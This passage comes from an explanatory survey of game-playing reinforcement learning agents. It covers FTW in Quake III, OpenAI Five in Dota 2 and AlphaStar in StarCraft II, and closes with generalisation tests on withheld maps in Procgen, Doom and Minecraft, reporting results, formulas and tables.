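E[R] is the expected return, P is the slow network's prediction of z, and Q is the fast network's revised version. Both are probability distributions, and D measures how far Q departs from P. The agent receives a small penalty whenever the fast network overrides the slow one, so the fast network does this mainly when new information raises the expected return by more than the penalty. This encourages consistent sequences of actions and the use of memory. FTW also has a separate memory store, which it used mostly to recall the entrances to the two bases after finding them.

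A test without opponents shows how much these parts helped. Pairs of agents had to fetch as many flags as possible on unseen indoor maps. The first four agents in the table had never trained on this task.

| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play with Quake III's points | 9 |
| Population with Quake III's points | 14 |
| Population with evolved rewards and a single LSTM | 23 |
| Full FTW agent | 37 |
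| Full FTW design, trained on fetching | 44 |

In a fetching task with no opponents to tag, FTW collected 84% as many flags as an agent of the same design that had specialised in fetching, so good aim can't explain its score.

### The tournament with 40 people

DeepMind recruited 40 people with experience of first-person games and divided them into five groups of eight. After two practice games against scripted bots, each person played seven matches on unfamiliar indoor maps in random pairs. The players did not know which of the others were agents and could not talk to each other.

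On average, two people captured 16 fewer flags per match than two FTW agents. No pair of people beat a pair of agents, but a person and an agent together did in 5% of matches. This suggests that the agents could play with unfamiliar partners, though the agent may have contributed more than the person to those wins. DeepMind also reports in *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) that participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

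The researchers also gave every player an Elo rating, a measure of skill first used in chess. They added up the ratings on each team and estimated its chance of winning as

P(blue wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(B − R)/400))

where B and R are the blue and red totals. Two players rated 1,600 would have a 76% chance against two rated 1,500. FTW's rating reached nearly 1,600, compared with 1,000 for a fairly strong scripted bot and about 500 for an agent acting at random. It overtook the average human group after about 100,000 training games and the strongest fifth of the participants after about 180,000, out of 450,000. But adding up individual ratings assumes that two players are equally effective with any partner, so the ratings can't show how well a particular pair works together.

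Faster reactions and better aim explain part of the agents' success. FTW took an average of 258 milliseconds to try to tag an opponent who had just come into view, while people took 559. Its tagging accuracy was 80%, compared with 48% for people. People had a sharper image and finer controls, which may be why 17% of their tags were at long range, compared with 0.5% of the agents'. When the researchers discarded enough of FTW's successful tags to cut its accuracy to 40%, its win rate against a pair of mid-level bots fell from 100% to 90%.

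DeepMind later trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won 21% of matches against them, and intermediate players won 12%. These agents tagged opponents about as often as people did but picked up and captured more flags, so their advantage came largely from how they moved around the map and handled the flags.

### Professional testers find a winning strategy

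Participants had little time to study the agents in seven matches, so DeepMind asked two professional games testers to play repeatedly against the same pair of FTW agents while talking freely. The testers began on a particularly complex map that the agents had not trained on. After six hours, they could win consistently. They had drawn maps, worked out which routes the agents preferred and coordinated their captures to avoid them.

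The testers then played on a newly generated map in every match. After a total of 12 hours of practice, they won only 25% of these matches and drew 6.3%. IEEE Spectrum notes that their success on the fixed map appeared in a supplementary document, not in the *Science* paper.

Across the two tests, FTW played well on new maps but was vulnerable to opponents who had time to study it on one of them. The testers learned between matches on the fixed map, while the agents' networks stayed the same and the agents tended to repeat their routes. Changing the map every time made those routes harder to predict. The defeats on the fixed map therefore do not show that FTW generalised badly to that map.

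### OpenAI Five and 45,000 years of Dota 2

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five, and a match usually lasts about 45 minutes. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities and gathers gold and experience. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Minor computer-controlled units called creeps march towards each base throughout the match.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI simplified the game. Both teams chose from 17 heroes instead of 117, and OpenAI removed a few items that let a player control several units. Hand-written rules decided which items to buy. The agent received about 16,000 numbers describing everything its team could see, while a person has to click around the map to find the same information. The agent acted 7.5 times a second and reacted in 217 milliseconds on average.

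Five copies of one network, with 159 million parameters, controlled the five Dota 2 heroes. The network learned through self-play, playing 80% of games against its current version and 20% against earlier ones. The older opponents kept it from forgetting how to handle strategies that its latest version no longer used. OpenAI also varied the heroes, their starting strength and the items they bought, because human opponents would create situations that might never arise in self-play.

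Besides winning, the agent received shaping rewards for events such as kills and collecting resources, minus whatever the other team earned. The researchers gradually made it care more about distant rewards. They measured its time horizon as

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the 0.133 seconds between decisions and γ is the discount factor. Over the project, H rose from one minute to 14, which means that γ rose from about 0.9978 to 0.9998.

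OpenAI Five trained from June 2018 to April 2019 and at its peak used 1,536 graphics processors to update the network alone. OpenAI (2019) estimates its total experience at about 45,000 years of play. By comparison, an FTW agent in Quake III played 450,000 five-minute games, or about four years.

This experience covered only a small part of Dota 2. Before the championship match, OpenAI spent several weeks training with 25 heroes and reached roughly the level of the top 5% of players, but not professional level. In an early-stage experiment, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. Both results concern how long it takes to learn more heroes, not whether the agent can handle one it has never met. The small pool of 17 heroes also made it easier to choose a team, because OpenAI could estimate the chance of winning for all 4.9 million possible match-ups in advance. Irpan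 (2019) points out that this would not work with the full set of heroes.

### The world champions and the public

In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, Dota 2's main championship. It then won all 12 of its listed games against professional teams between October 2018 and April 2019. The last two were against OG, the reigning world champions, on 13 April.

A 2–0 result is weak evidence of how often one team would beat another, because a team with an even chance in each game would win both a quarter of the time. The earlier victories make luck unlikely to explain the result, but professionals in a short match have little opportunity to experiment. OpenAI therefore let the public play against the agent for four days in April 2019. Berner and colleagues report that it won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%).

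That figure includes 3,140 games that people abandoned, some before play began. Without them, the win rate is 99.0%. The average also depends heavily on who played, and many teams were much weaker than OG. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that most of the 115 players who beat the agent held the game's highest rank.

Only 29 of the 3,193 teams, about one in 110, won a game. If OpenAI had invited ten of these teams at random, the chance of including any of the 29 would have been about 9%. A weakness that few teams can exploit is therefore easy to miss in a handful of matches. But thousands of games against weaker teams may never put the agent in the difficult positions that a top professional team can create.

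The losses were also unevenly spread. One team won ten games in a row, almost a quarter of all human victories, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three others won three in a row. According to ONE Esports, the team with ten wins kept using split-pushing, which means attacking buildings in different parts of the map while avoiding large fights. This may have worked because OpenAI Five relied heavily on group battles. OpenAI Five trained only on self-play, so it could not learn from these defeats, and the team could repeat the tactic.

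Even so, OpenAI Five was much harder to exploit than OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot of 2017. OpenAI reported that in more than 1,000 games at a public event, players found three kinds of trick that beat the 2017 bot, including luring a crowd of creeps into chasing them. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found such easy tricks against OpenAI Five.

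OpenAI also put people and agents on the same team. The agents had trained only with copies of themselves, yet they could play alongside people without further training, which surprised their developers. Testers said they felt supported by their agent teammates. This is weaker evidence than the Quake III tournament because it rests on testers' impressions rather than on how often mixed teams won.

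### Surgery: changing the game without starting again

During those ten months, Dota 2's publisher updated the game several times, and OpenAI kept changing what the agent could observe and do. Some of these changes required a network of a different size. Retraining from scratch each time would have been too expensive, so OpenAI used a method it called surgery, which transfers the trained network into a new one that initially plays just as well.

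The simplest case is adding a unit to a layer. Suppose a unit outputs 3 and the next layer multiplies this by 2, giving 6. The researchers add a second unit with random incoming weights, which happens to output 0.7, and set its outgoing weight to zero:

2 × 3 + 0 × 0.7 = 6

The result is the same as before, but training can now change the zero if the new unit proves useful. New observations also enter the network with weights of zero. This method failed when OpenAI doubled the size of the LSTM, whose output feeds back into itself, so the researchers instead used random weights small enough not to harm the agent's play. *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* (2019) describes how to find automatically which weights to carry over.

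When the rules or available actions changed, OpenAI tried to introduce the change gradually, starting with a small share of the training games, because an abrupt change could do lasting damage to the agent's play. When the network was first allowed to decide when to pay to revive a dead hero, it chose badly and began to change the rest of its strategy to compensate. Updates to the game itself often caused less trouble, because the old policy played well enough under the new rules to adapt smoothly. This is some evidence that the agent could generalise to small rule changes. Its later success under those rules also depended on further training, so that success counts as fine-tuning, not a zero-shot result.

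To check how surgery had affected OpenAI Five, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing power used for OpenAI Five. Rerun beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games and was still improving when OpenAI stopped. Surgery had still saved time during development. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after each of 20 major changes would have taken 40 months instead of ten.

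Rerun also benefited from settings that the researchers had worked out during the first project, so its advantage may not be due entirely to the fresh start. Still, its victories showed how much room for improvement remained in an agent that had beaten the world champions and almost every public team.

### What followed

OpenAI retired OpenAI Five from competition in April 2019. DeepMind extended its methods to the full version of Quake III, with more items and maps used by professionals. Jaderberg and colleagues reported that the agents were beginning to challenge DeepMind's own researchers. *Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) developed the combination of fast and slow networks, and its agents won nearly 90% of Capture the Flag matches against fairly strong bots. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement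 learning* (2021) used a simpler grid version of the game to study how varied maps and training partners affect agents. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, built on the population idea by training in a league where some agents specialised in beating others.

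## AlphaStar and the StarCraft II ranked ladder

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, beat two professionals in December 2018, under conditions that many observers considered unfair. In 2019, a new version with tighter limits on its speed and view played anonymously on the ladder, the public system that matches and ranks players. It reached a higher rating than 99.8% of ranked players. The ladder games are good evidence that AlphaStar could handle unfamiliar human opponents, but it had already trained on the maps.

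Each StarCraft II player chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies. The ladder version of AlphaStar had a separate network for each race.

### From observation to action

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the version of AlphaStar that played on the ranked ladder. AlphaStar receives a list of visible units with their attributes, an overview map, and single numbers such as its resources. A transformer processes the list of units, comparing every unit with every other so that a unit's description can reflect the enemies around it. A convolutional network processes the map, and a few ordinary layers process the single numbers.

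"Scatter connections" then copy each unit's description to the unit's position on the map, which gives the convolutional network both the units and the terrain. The combined result enters an LSTM, which lets the agent remember, for example, an enemy building that its scout saw several minutes ago.

The agent then has to decide what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look at the game again. A player with 50 units can select about 10¹⁵ different groups of them. With 300 types of action and a target grid of 256 by 256 points, that makes about 2 × 10²² possibilities, not counting the choice of when to look next. Vinyals and colleagues estimate about 10²⁶ possible actions per step.

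No network could give each of these a separate score, so AlphaStar chooses one part at a time and feeds each choice into the next:

P(action) = P(what) · P(when | what) · P(which units | what, when) · P(where | what, when, which units)

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.5 to "attack". It then assigns 0.4 to a half-second wait, 0.3 to a certain group of soldiers and 0.2 to the entrance to the enemy base, each conditional on the choices before it. The probability of the whole action is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) describe an improved version that divides an action into seven parts, including whether to repeat it and whether to queue it behind earlier orders.

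AlphaStar selects units with a pointer network, which picks them from the unit list one at a time, so it can handle an army of any size, although the improved version is limited to 64 picks. The agent also chooses when to observe the game next, and it cannot react until then. It waits 370 milliseconds on average, and occasionally several seconds.

Vinyals and colleagues added parts one by one to an agent trained only to imitate human players, and tested each version against the game's "elite" built-in bot. The basic network won no games. Letting the agent choose how long to wait between actions raised its win rate to 7%. Adding a pointer network then raised it to 36%, a transformer to 71%, and scatter connections to 87%.

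### Learning from replays and then from results

AlphaStar first learned by behaviour cloning from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. In this stage the network usually received an extra input, z, which summarised the player's strategy by listing the first 20 units and buildings they made and everything that appeared later in the game. This let the same network learn many strategies and follow a particular one when given the matching z. Further training on 16,000 games won by very strong players raised its win rate against the elite bot from 87% to 96%. On the ladder, these imitation agents were rated above 84% of players.

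The agents then trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers did not discount the reward for the match result, so a win counted fully however long it took. Random exploration would almost never find a new strategy, because a player who switches from ground units to aircraft, for example, does worse until it has learned to use them. The researchers therefore kept the agents close to human play by penalising them when their action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation agent, and by sometimes giving them extra reward for following a strategy from a human game.

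An experiment on one map, with both sides playing Protoss, shows how much this mattered. Its ratings are on a scale where a bot that does nothing scores 0.

| Agent | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Very easy built-in bot | 418 |
| Elite built-in bot | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitation agent | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
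| The same, with human strategies z as well | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning added only 84 points when the agent started from human play, but 604 when human play also guided it during training. AlphaStar's ability to handle human strategies on the ladder therefore depended heavily on human games.

The learning algorithm is an actor-critic method with some changes for long games. During training, the critic also sees the opponent's side of the game, which makes its predictions more accurate. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained this way won 82% of games, compared with 22% when the critic saw only their own side. A new "upgoing" update stops a late mistake from spoiling the lesson of an earlier good move. It replaces the usual return with

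Gₜ = rₜ + Gₜ₊₁ if the next action is at least as good as the critic expected, and Gₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) otherwise

Here V is the critic's prediction. Suppose the agent scouts well and reaches a position with a predicted return of 0.4, then blunders and loses. The ordinary return for scouting would be −1, but the upgoing return is 0.4. Adding the upgoing update raised the win rate from 73% to 82%.

### Why self-play can go round in circles

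In StarCraft II, as in rock-paper-scissors, strategy A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A. If a rock-paper-scissors agent plays scissors 80% of the time, and rock and paper 10% each, the best reply is rock, so training against a copy of itself shifts it towards rock. Once the copy also plays mostly rock, the best reply becomes paper, then scissors again. Each version beats the one before it, but the agent never improves overall.

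One remedy, which OpenAI Five's training also used, is to keep old versions as opponents. Suppose the league contains three frozen players, one for each move. If the agent meets them equally often, each move wins as often as it loses, so the agent has no reason to give up its habit of playing scissors. AlphaStar's method, prioritised fictitious self-play, instead chooses opponents in proportion to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p controls how strongly it favours the hardest ones. With p = 1 and draws counted as half a win, the shares are:

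| Frozen opponent | Agent's win rate x | 1 − x | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.15 | 0.85 | 57% |
| Always scissors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Always paper | 0.85 | 0.15 | 10% |

If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, scissors now averages −0.47 per game, while rock and paper each average +0.23, so the agent plays scissors less and the other two more. Once it plays each move a third of the time, no opponent can exploit it. It wins half its games against everyone, so the three opponents appear equally often, and changing its mix of moves would not improve its average score.

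In the one-map experiment, an agent trained by pure self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for one trained on a mixture of self-play and prioritised matches. But its win rate against its hardest past version averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. The self-play agent was forgetting how to beat old strategies, and its high average rating did not reflect this.

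### The league

The full league trained 12 agents at once, four for each race. During training, the program saved frozen copies of them to use as further opponents, and eventually there were almost 900 copies.

| Type and number | Opponents | Return to the imitation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents, 3 | Current main agents in 35% of games, all frozen players in 50%, and opponents that had exploited them or that they had forgotten how to beat in 15% | Never |
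| Main exploiters, 3 | Current main agents, and sometimes their earlier versions while the exploiter wins under 20% of games | Every time the program saves a copy |
| League exploiters, 6 | All frozen players | 25% chance when the program saves a copy |

Only the main agents played on the ladder. A main exploiter is trained to beat the current main agents, even with a strategy that would fail against everybody else. The program saves a copy once the exploiter wins more than 70% of games against all three main agents, or after a time limit, and the main agents then have to learn to beat that copy. League exploiters are trained to find strategies that no player in the league can handle. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of the ladder results, compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing weaknesses instead of trying to beat everyone.

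In the one-map experiment, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Among the full league's Protoss players, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents. The newer main agents had mostly learned to beat the older ones without losing to others.

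The researchers also held out 17 strategies, including early flying units and the "cannon rush", in which a player builds gun turrets beside the enemy base in the opening minutes. They trained separate agents to follow these strategies, and the main agents beat a growing share of these opponents as league training progressed. But the held-out agents were trained with the same method and human data as the main agents, so they were an easier test than human players.

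Training needed a great deal of computing power. Each of the 12 agents played 16,000 matches at a time and used 32 of Google's specialised processors for 44 days.

### Ten wins and one live defeat

DeepMind first showed AlphaStar on 24 January 2019, in a broadcast that included recordings of ten games from the previous month. In those games, according to DeepMind's announcement that day, *AlphaStar* (2019), an earlier version beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. Every game was played on the map Catalyst, with both sides playing Protoss. TLO normally plays Zerg, but MaNa was one of the world's ten strongest Protoss players.

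The professionals had little chance to study their opponent. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) notes that they faced a different agent in each of the 11 games, ten recorded and one live. A habit that MaNa noticed in one game might therefore be absent in the next.

During the recorded games, AlphaStar could see visible units across the whole map at once, while a person has to move a camera. For the live game against MaNa, DeepMind used a new agent that controlled a camera and had trained for seven days. This agent rated above 7,000 on DeepMind's internal scale, almost as high as an agent without the restriction. MaNa won by repeatedly threatening the agent's base with a transport aircraft, which it answered by marching its whole army back and forth. The internal ratings came from games between agents, which may never have tried this tactic.

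Korzekwa suggests three explanations: the difficulty of using a camera, too little training, and a weakness that the earlier agents shared. He favours the first two. This agent had trained for about as long as the agents that faced TLO, which had lost 94% of their training games against the agents that later beat MaNa. But one game is not enough to show which explanation is right, and MaNa did not use the same tactic against the earlier agents.

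### Did speed or strategy win?

DeepMind argued in January that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. It averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and reacted after 350 milliseconds on average. The high internal rating of the camera agent, which had to move its view around the map, suggested that the wider view was not decisive either.

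Critics replied that average action rates don't show how fast AlphaStar acted in battle. Boing Boing reported Aleksi Pietikäinen's argument that AlphaStar had copied people's habit of clicking unnecessarily, which forced DeepMind to set loose speed limits. In his view, AlphaStar could then use the spare actions for precise bursts that no person could match. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that keyboard settings that rapidly repeated commands had inflated TLO's average, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions sometimes exceeded those of both human players.

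Korzekwa compared AlphaStar's five recorded wins over MaNa with 15 games between human professionals, measuring actions per minute in the busiest five-second periods. The professionals often reached 550 to 600 outside combat, partly by holding down a key or switching between groups of units without giving orders. In combat they usually peaked at 200 to 350, and Korzekwa found no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar averaged over 400 in 14 combat periods and over 500 in six of them, with perfect accuracy. Its lowest combat peak in a win was just under 500, while one professional won with a peak of 215.

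Korzekwa had to judge by eye which actions belonged to combat, and the replay software's timing was slightly off. Still, the differences are large, and MaNa attributed AlphaStar's victories to its control of its units. Speed probably played a substantial part in the 2018 results, though nobody has measured how often AlphaStar would have won without it.

DeepMind gave a more convincing reply by changing the conditions for the ladder version, which had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. The game's counter can record one of these as up to three actions, so the displayed figure could be higher. TLO, who helped set the limits, considered AlphaStar's control excellent but theoretically achievable by a person.

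On the ladder, AlphaStar's Terran agent averaged 183 effective actions a minute and peaked at 571, while human Terran players averaged 174 and peaked at 873. The ladder results therefore do not depend on superhuman bursts of clicking. But AlphaStar could select units anywhere on the map, and it could aim more precisely than a person outside the camera's view, though less precisely within it.

Vinyals and colleagues also tested different speed limits in their one-map experiment. Halving the ladder limit barely changed the agent's rating, from 1,540 to 1,536, but cutting it to a tenth reduced the rating to 1,145. Doubling the limit reduced it to 1,411, possibly because the agent spent more of its training on fine control and less on learning varied strategies. These ratings came from games against other agents, so slowing AlphaStar down might have weakened it more against people.

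### Ninety final games on the ladder

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on the European ladder at three stages of training, with 360 games in total. Opponents had agreed that they might meet the agent but did not know when they were playing it. The ladder rates players by Match Making Rating (MMR), which works much like Elo. The imitation agents averaged 3,699. After 27 days of league training AlphaStar was in the top 0.5% of players, and after 44 days it had these results:

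| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Ranked players below it | Final games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 of 30 |

All three ratings were in the Grandmaster range, a league for the top 200 players in each region. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* puts AlphaStar in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players, which would leave roughly 135 people above it.

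The rating model gives a sense of how strong that is. It estimates a player's chance of winning as

P(win) ≈ Φ((r₁ − r₂) / 568)

where r₁ and r₂ are the player's and opponent's ratings and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Vinyals and colleagues calculated a rating of 6,334 for TLO from 200 of his ladder games. Against an opponent with that rating, AlphaStar's Protoss agent would win about 46% of games and its Zerg agent about 19%. The ladder version was therefore close to professional level with its best race but well short of it with its weakest. Thirty games also leave considerable uncertainty, since 18 wins would be unsurprising for a player whose true win rate was anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

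The ladder was nevertheless a much broader test than the 2018 matches. The matchmaking system chose the opponents, who played all three races, and AlphaStar received no information about who they were. Its results against stronger and weaker players followed the rating model about as closely as human results do. An agent that had only learned to beat other members of its league would probably have lost far more often to people. AlphaStar had also been trained on nearly a million human games, so its new opponents often used strategies it had already seen.

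### New maps, new rules and opponents who prepare

Blizzard, the game's publisher, changed the set of ladder maps a few weeks before the test. DeepMind did not retrain AlphaStar for the new maps and had it play only on the four that remained from the old set of seven. This was fair to its opponents, because human players may also limit themselves to four maps, but it meant that the test did not compare AlphaStar's play on familiar and unfamiliar maps. DeepMind had once accidentally run its earlier agents on ladder maps other than Catalyst, their training map. Vinyals said that they still played quite well, though not as well as on Catalyst, but he gave no figures.

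The ladder games provide only slightly more evidence about changed rules. AlphaStar learned from human replays from versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6 and played on version 4.9.3. Mathieu and colleagues judged the rule differences between 4.8.2 and 4.9.2 small enough to ignore, so this was a mild change. The researchers did not compare AlphaStar's results before and after an update. AlphaStar played all three races, but each network had trained with the race it played, so the results don't show that one policy can adapt to new units. StarCraft II mini-games and the SMACv2 benchmark test changes in tasks and units more directly.

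Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ladder did not measure how easily a person could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. DeepMind stopped the second stage of testing early because players had begun to identify the agent, and it spread the final games over several accounts. Unlike these opponents, the Quake III testers could play repeatedly against the agents, and they needed six hours to find a winning strategy.

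Some evidence suggests that preparation would have helped. Korzekwa describes replays, probably of AlphaStar, in which the agent trapped itself behind its own buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous passage or kept using a failing tactic. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues found from DeepMind's published replays that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively and lost easily to Grandmasters who used unusual strategies such as the cannon rush. DeepMind's researchers had used the cannon rush, among other strategies, to check the league's robustness, but beating an agent's version of a strategy evidently did not guarantee success against a strong human player's.

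*FightLadder* (2024) found a similar weakness in agents trained to play a fighting game. League training made them harder to exploit, but people could still beat them fairly consistently with simple tricks, such as defending and then kicking low at the right moment.

### Later agents trained on replays or in leagues

Mathieu and colleagues studied how well an agent could play if it learned only from human games and played no matches during training. Their data came from 1.4 million games on ten maps. Unlike the original AlphaStar, their agent used one network to play all three races. The network also received the rating of the player it was copying. During tests, the researchers set this input to its maximum so that the agent would imitate the best players.

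The best agents in "AlphaStar Unplugged" won 90% of games against the original AlphaStar's imitation agent. They first learned to copy human players and predict who would win, then used those predictions to improve on the copied policy. Several methods that had worked in simpler games did worse than plain imitation, and some won no games against the weakest test opponent. The agents were tested on the same ten maps they had trained on, so this evaluation also didn't measure performance on new maps.

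ROA-Star, an agent Huang and colleagues presented in 2023, addresses two of AlphaStar's weaknesses. When they rebuilt AlphaStar's league, they found that its exploiters gradually stopped finding flaws in the main agent as it became stronger. They therefore gave some exploiters a specific human strategy to follow. Some of these refine strategies the main agent already wins with often, and others try strategies it has barely learned to carry out.

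The second change encourages scouting. A separate network predicts which units, buildings and technologies the opponent is hiding, and the agent earns a reward when new information improves the prediction:

r = max(H(now) − lowest H in the next 30 seconds, 0)

H measures the prediction error. If H falls from 2.0 to 1.4 after the agent sends a scout, the reward is 0.6. If H only rises, the reward is 0, because predictions naturally become harder as a game goes on.

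ROA-Star trained with 2,400 simultaneous games per agent, compared with AlphaStar's 16,000. Huang and colleagues then had professionals play against it repeatedly, with both sides playing Protoss.

| Professional | Rank among Protoss players | ROA-Star's wins | ROA-Star's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| herO | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Jieshi | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Cyan | 25 | 12 | 8 |
| MacSed | 39 | 10 | 10 |

ROA-Star won 35 of 65 games (54%) overall. Huang and colleagues call the agent superhuman, but a player evenly matched with its opponents could easily achieve the same score. More importantly, none of the three professionals who each played 20 games won a majority. AlphaStar never faced a comparable test on the ladder. However, the totals do not show whether the professionals did better towards the end of a series, which would be the clearest sign that they were learning to exploit the agent.

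League training requires a lot of computation, which remains an obstacle. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) describes AlphaStar's computing requirements as prohibitive and its generalisation as limited. That paper and *Compiled Agency* (2026) are part of newer work that uses language models to choose strategies or write programs that play StarCraft II.

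## Tests on withheld levels, units and tasks

Contests and ranked games show how an agent plays under new conditions, but several conditions usually change at once. To learn which changes an agent can handle, researchers keep the training set fixed, change one feature of the game and compare the scores. In such tests, agents trained on varied levels have often done well on new levels of the same kind but much worse on larger mazes. An agent can also score well on new levels despite having learned the wrong goal.

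### Changing one thing at a time

The basic test is fair when the same program generates the training levels and the withheld ones, because both sets are then about equally difficult on average and a generalisation gap must come from unfamiliarity. Arnold's training and test maps in Doom were not guaranteed to be equally difficult.

Researchers sometimes design test levels to differ from the training levels, for instance by making them larger. Scores may then fall simply because a large maze takes longer to cross. Comparing the agent with one trained on large mazes would separate this effect from unfamiliarity, but most of the experiments in this section lack that comparison.

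Cobbe and colleagues helped to make testing on withheld levels standard with CoinRun, their two-dimensional platform game. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) extended the method to Procgen, a set of 16 two-dimensional games, and recommended training on 500 levels of each. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to score as well on withheld levels as on those they had trained on.

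### Unseen mazes in Doom

Harries, Lee and colleagues applied the method to Doom in *MazeExplorer*. Their program generates mazes in which the agent has to find nine keys, each worth one point. They first trained agents in a single maze of 10 by 10 cells, with a fixed starting point and fixed key positions. Agents trained with each of the four learning algorithms they tried mastered this maze but did noticeably worse in others.

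They then took one algorithm and varied the number of training mazes, the starting point and the positions of the keys. They tested every version on the same six unseen mazes, three of the original size and three of 20 by 20 cells.

| Training mazes | Starting point | Keys | Keys found, 10×10 | Keys found, 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | – | – | 2.32 | 0.60 |
| 1 | Fixed | Fixed | 5.26 | 1.89 |
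| 1 | Fixed | Random | 7.49 | 2.76 |
| 1 | Random | Fixed | 7.68 | 3.50 |
| 1 | Random | Random | 8.16 | 4.05 |
| 10 | Fixed | Fixed | 8.18 | 4.20 |
| 10 | Fixed | Random | 8.01 | 4.07 |
| 10 | Random | Fixed | 8.31 | 4.34 |
| 10 | Random | Random | 8.34 | 4.29 |

An untrained agent found 2.32 keys by wandering. Training in one fixed maze added about three keys, and training with everything randomised added six. A single maze with random starting points and keys gave almost the same result (8.16) as ten fixed mazes (8.18), although Harries and colleagues conclude that using several mazes helped most. The agent apparently did not need many layouts to learn to search for keys, as long as it could not succeed by memorising a route.

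Even the best agents found fewer than half the keys in the larger mazes. Those mazes have nine keys, like the smaller ones, but four times the area, and the time limit was 2,100 steps in both. An agent that searched just as well would therefore find fewer keys. Without an agent trained in large mazes for comparison, it is unclear how much of the drop comes from poor generalisation.

MazeExplorer can also change the textures of the walls, floor and ceiling in every episode. With this option on, the standard algorithms failed to learn even a fixed maze. Varied textures do not make learning impossible, since IntelAct, the 2016 Doom contest winner, had learned from 90 versions of a maze with different textures. But its method gave it feedback at every step, while an agent in MazeExplorer gets a reward only when it reaches a key.

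*LevDoom* (Tomilin, Dai and colleagues, 2022) arranges modified Doom scenarios by difficulty, with visual and gameplay changes that increase with each level. Unlike a single set of test maps, a graded series can show roughly how much change an agent tolerates. Several popular algorithms failed in the modified scenarios, and the higher levels were harder for them, as intended.

### Longer corridors and larger mazes in Minecraft

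In a maze, an agent may also need to remember something it saw much earlier. Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Control of Memory, Active Perception, and Action in Minecraft*, tested whether agents could do this in mazes larger than the ones they trained in. In the simplest task, a coloured block stands near the start of a corridor. If it is yellow, the agent must go to a red block at the far end, and if it is green, to a blue one. The researchers trained the agents in corridors 5, 7 and 9 blocks long, then tested them at lengths from 4 to 40.

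The researchers compared two existing designs with new ones that store recent frames in a separate memory. For each stored frame i, the network keeps a key kᵢ, which it uses to find the frame, and a value vᵢ, which holds the frame's content. A set of numbers h describes the agent's present situation. The network compares h with every key and retrieves a weighted mixture of the values:

pᵢ = exp(h·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(h·kⱼ)

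o = Σᵢ pᵢ·vᵢ

Suppose the memory holds three frames whose keys match the present situation with scores of 4, 1 and 0. The weights are then 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the agent retrieves almost everything from the first frame. In the best design, an LSTM produces h and also receives what the agent retrieved at the previous step. When this agent reached the end of a long corridor, it put most of its weight on the frame showing the coloured block.

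The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent reached the correct goal.

| Corridor length | Last 12 frames only | LSTM | Memory | Memory with LSTM and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (in training) | 99.0 | 98.4 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 96.5 | 97.4 | 98.2 | 99.6 |
| 15 | 50.7 | 83.3 | 96.7 | 97.4 |
| 20 | 48.3 | 63.6 | 97.2 | 98.8 |
| 30 | 48.6 | 60.5 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
| 40 | 46.6 | 59.2 | 77.2 | 89.0 |

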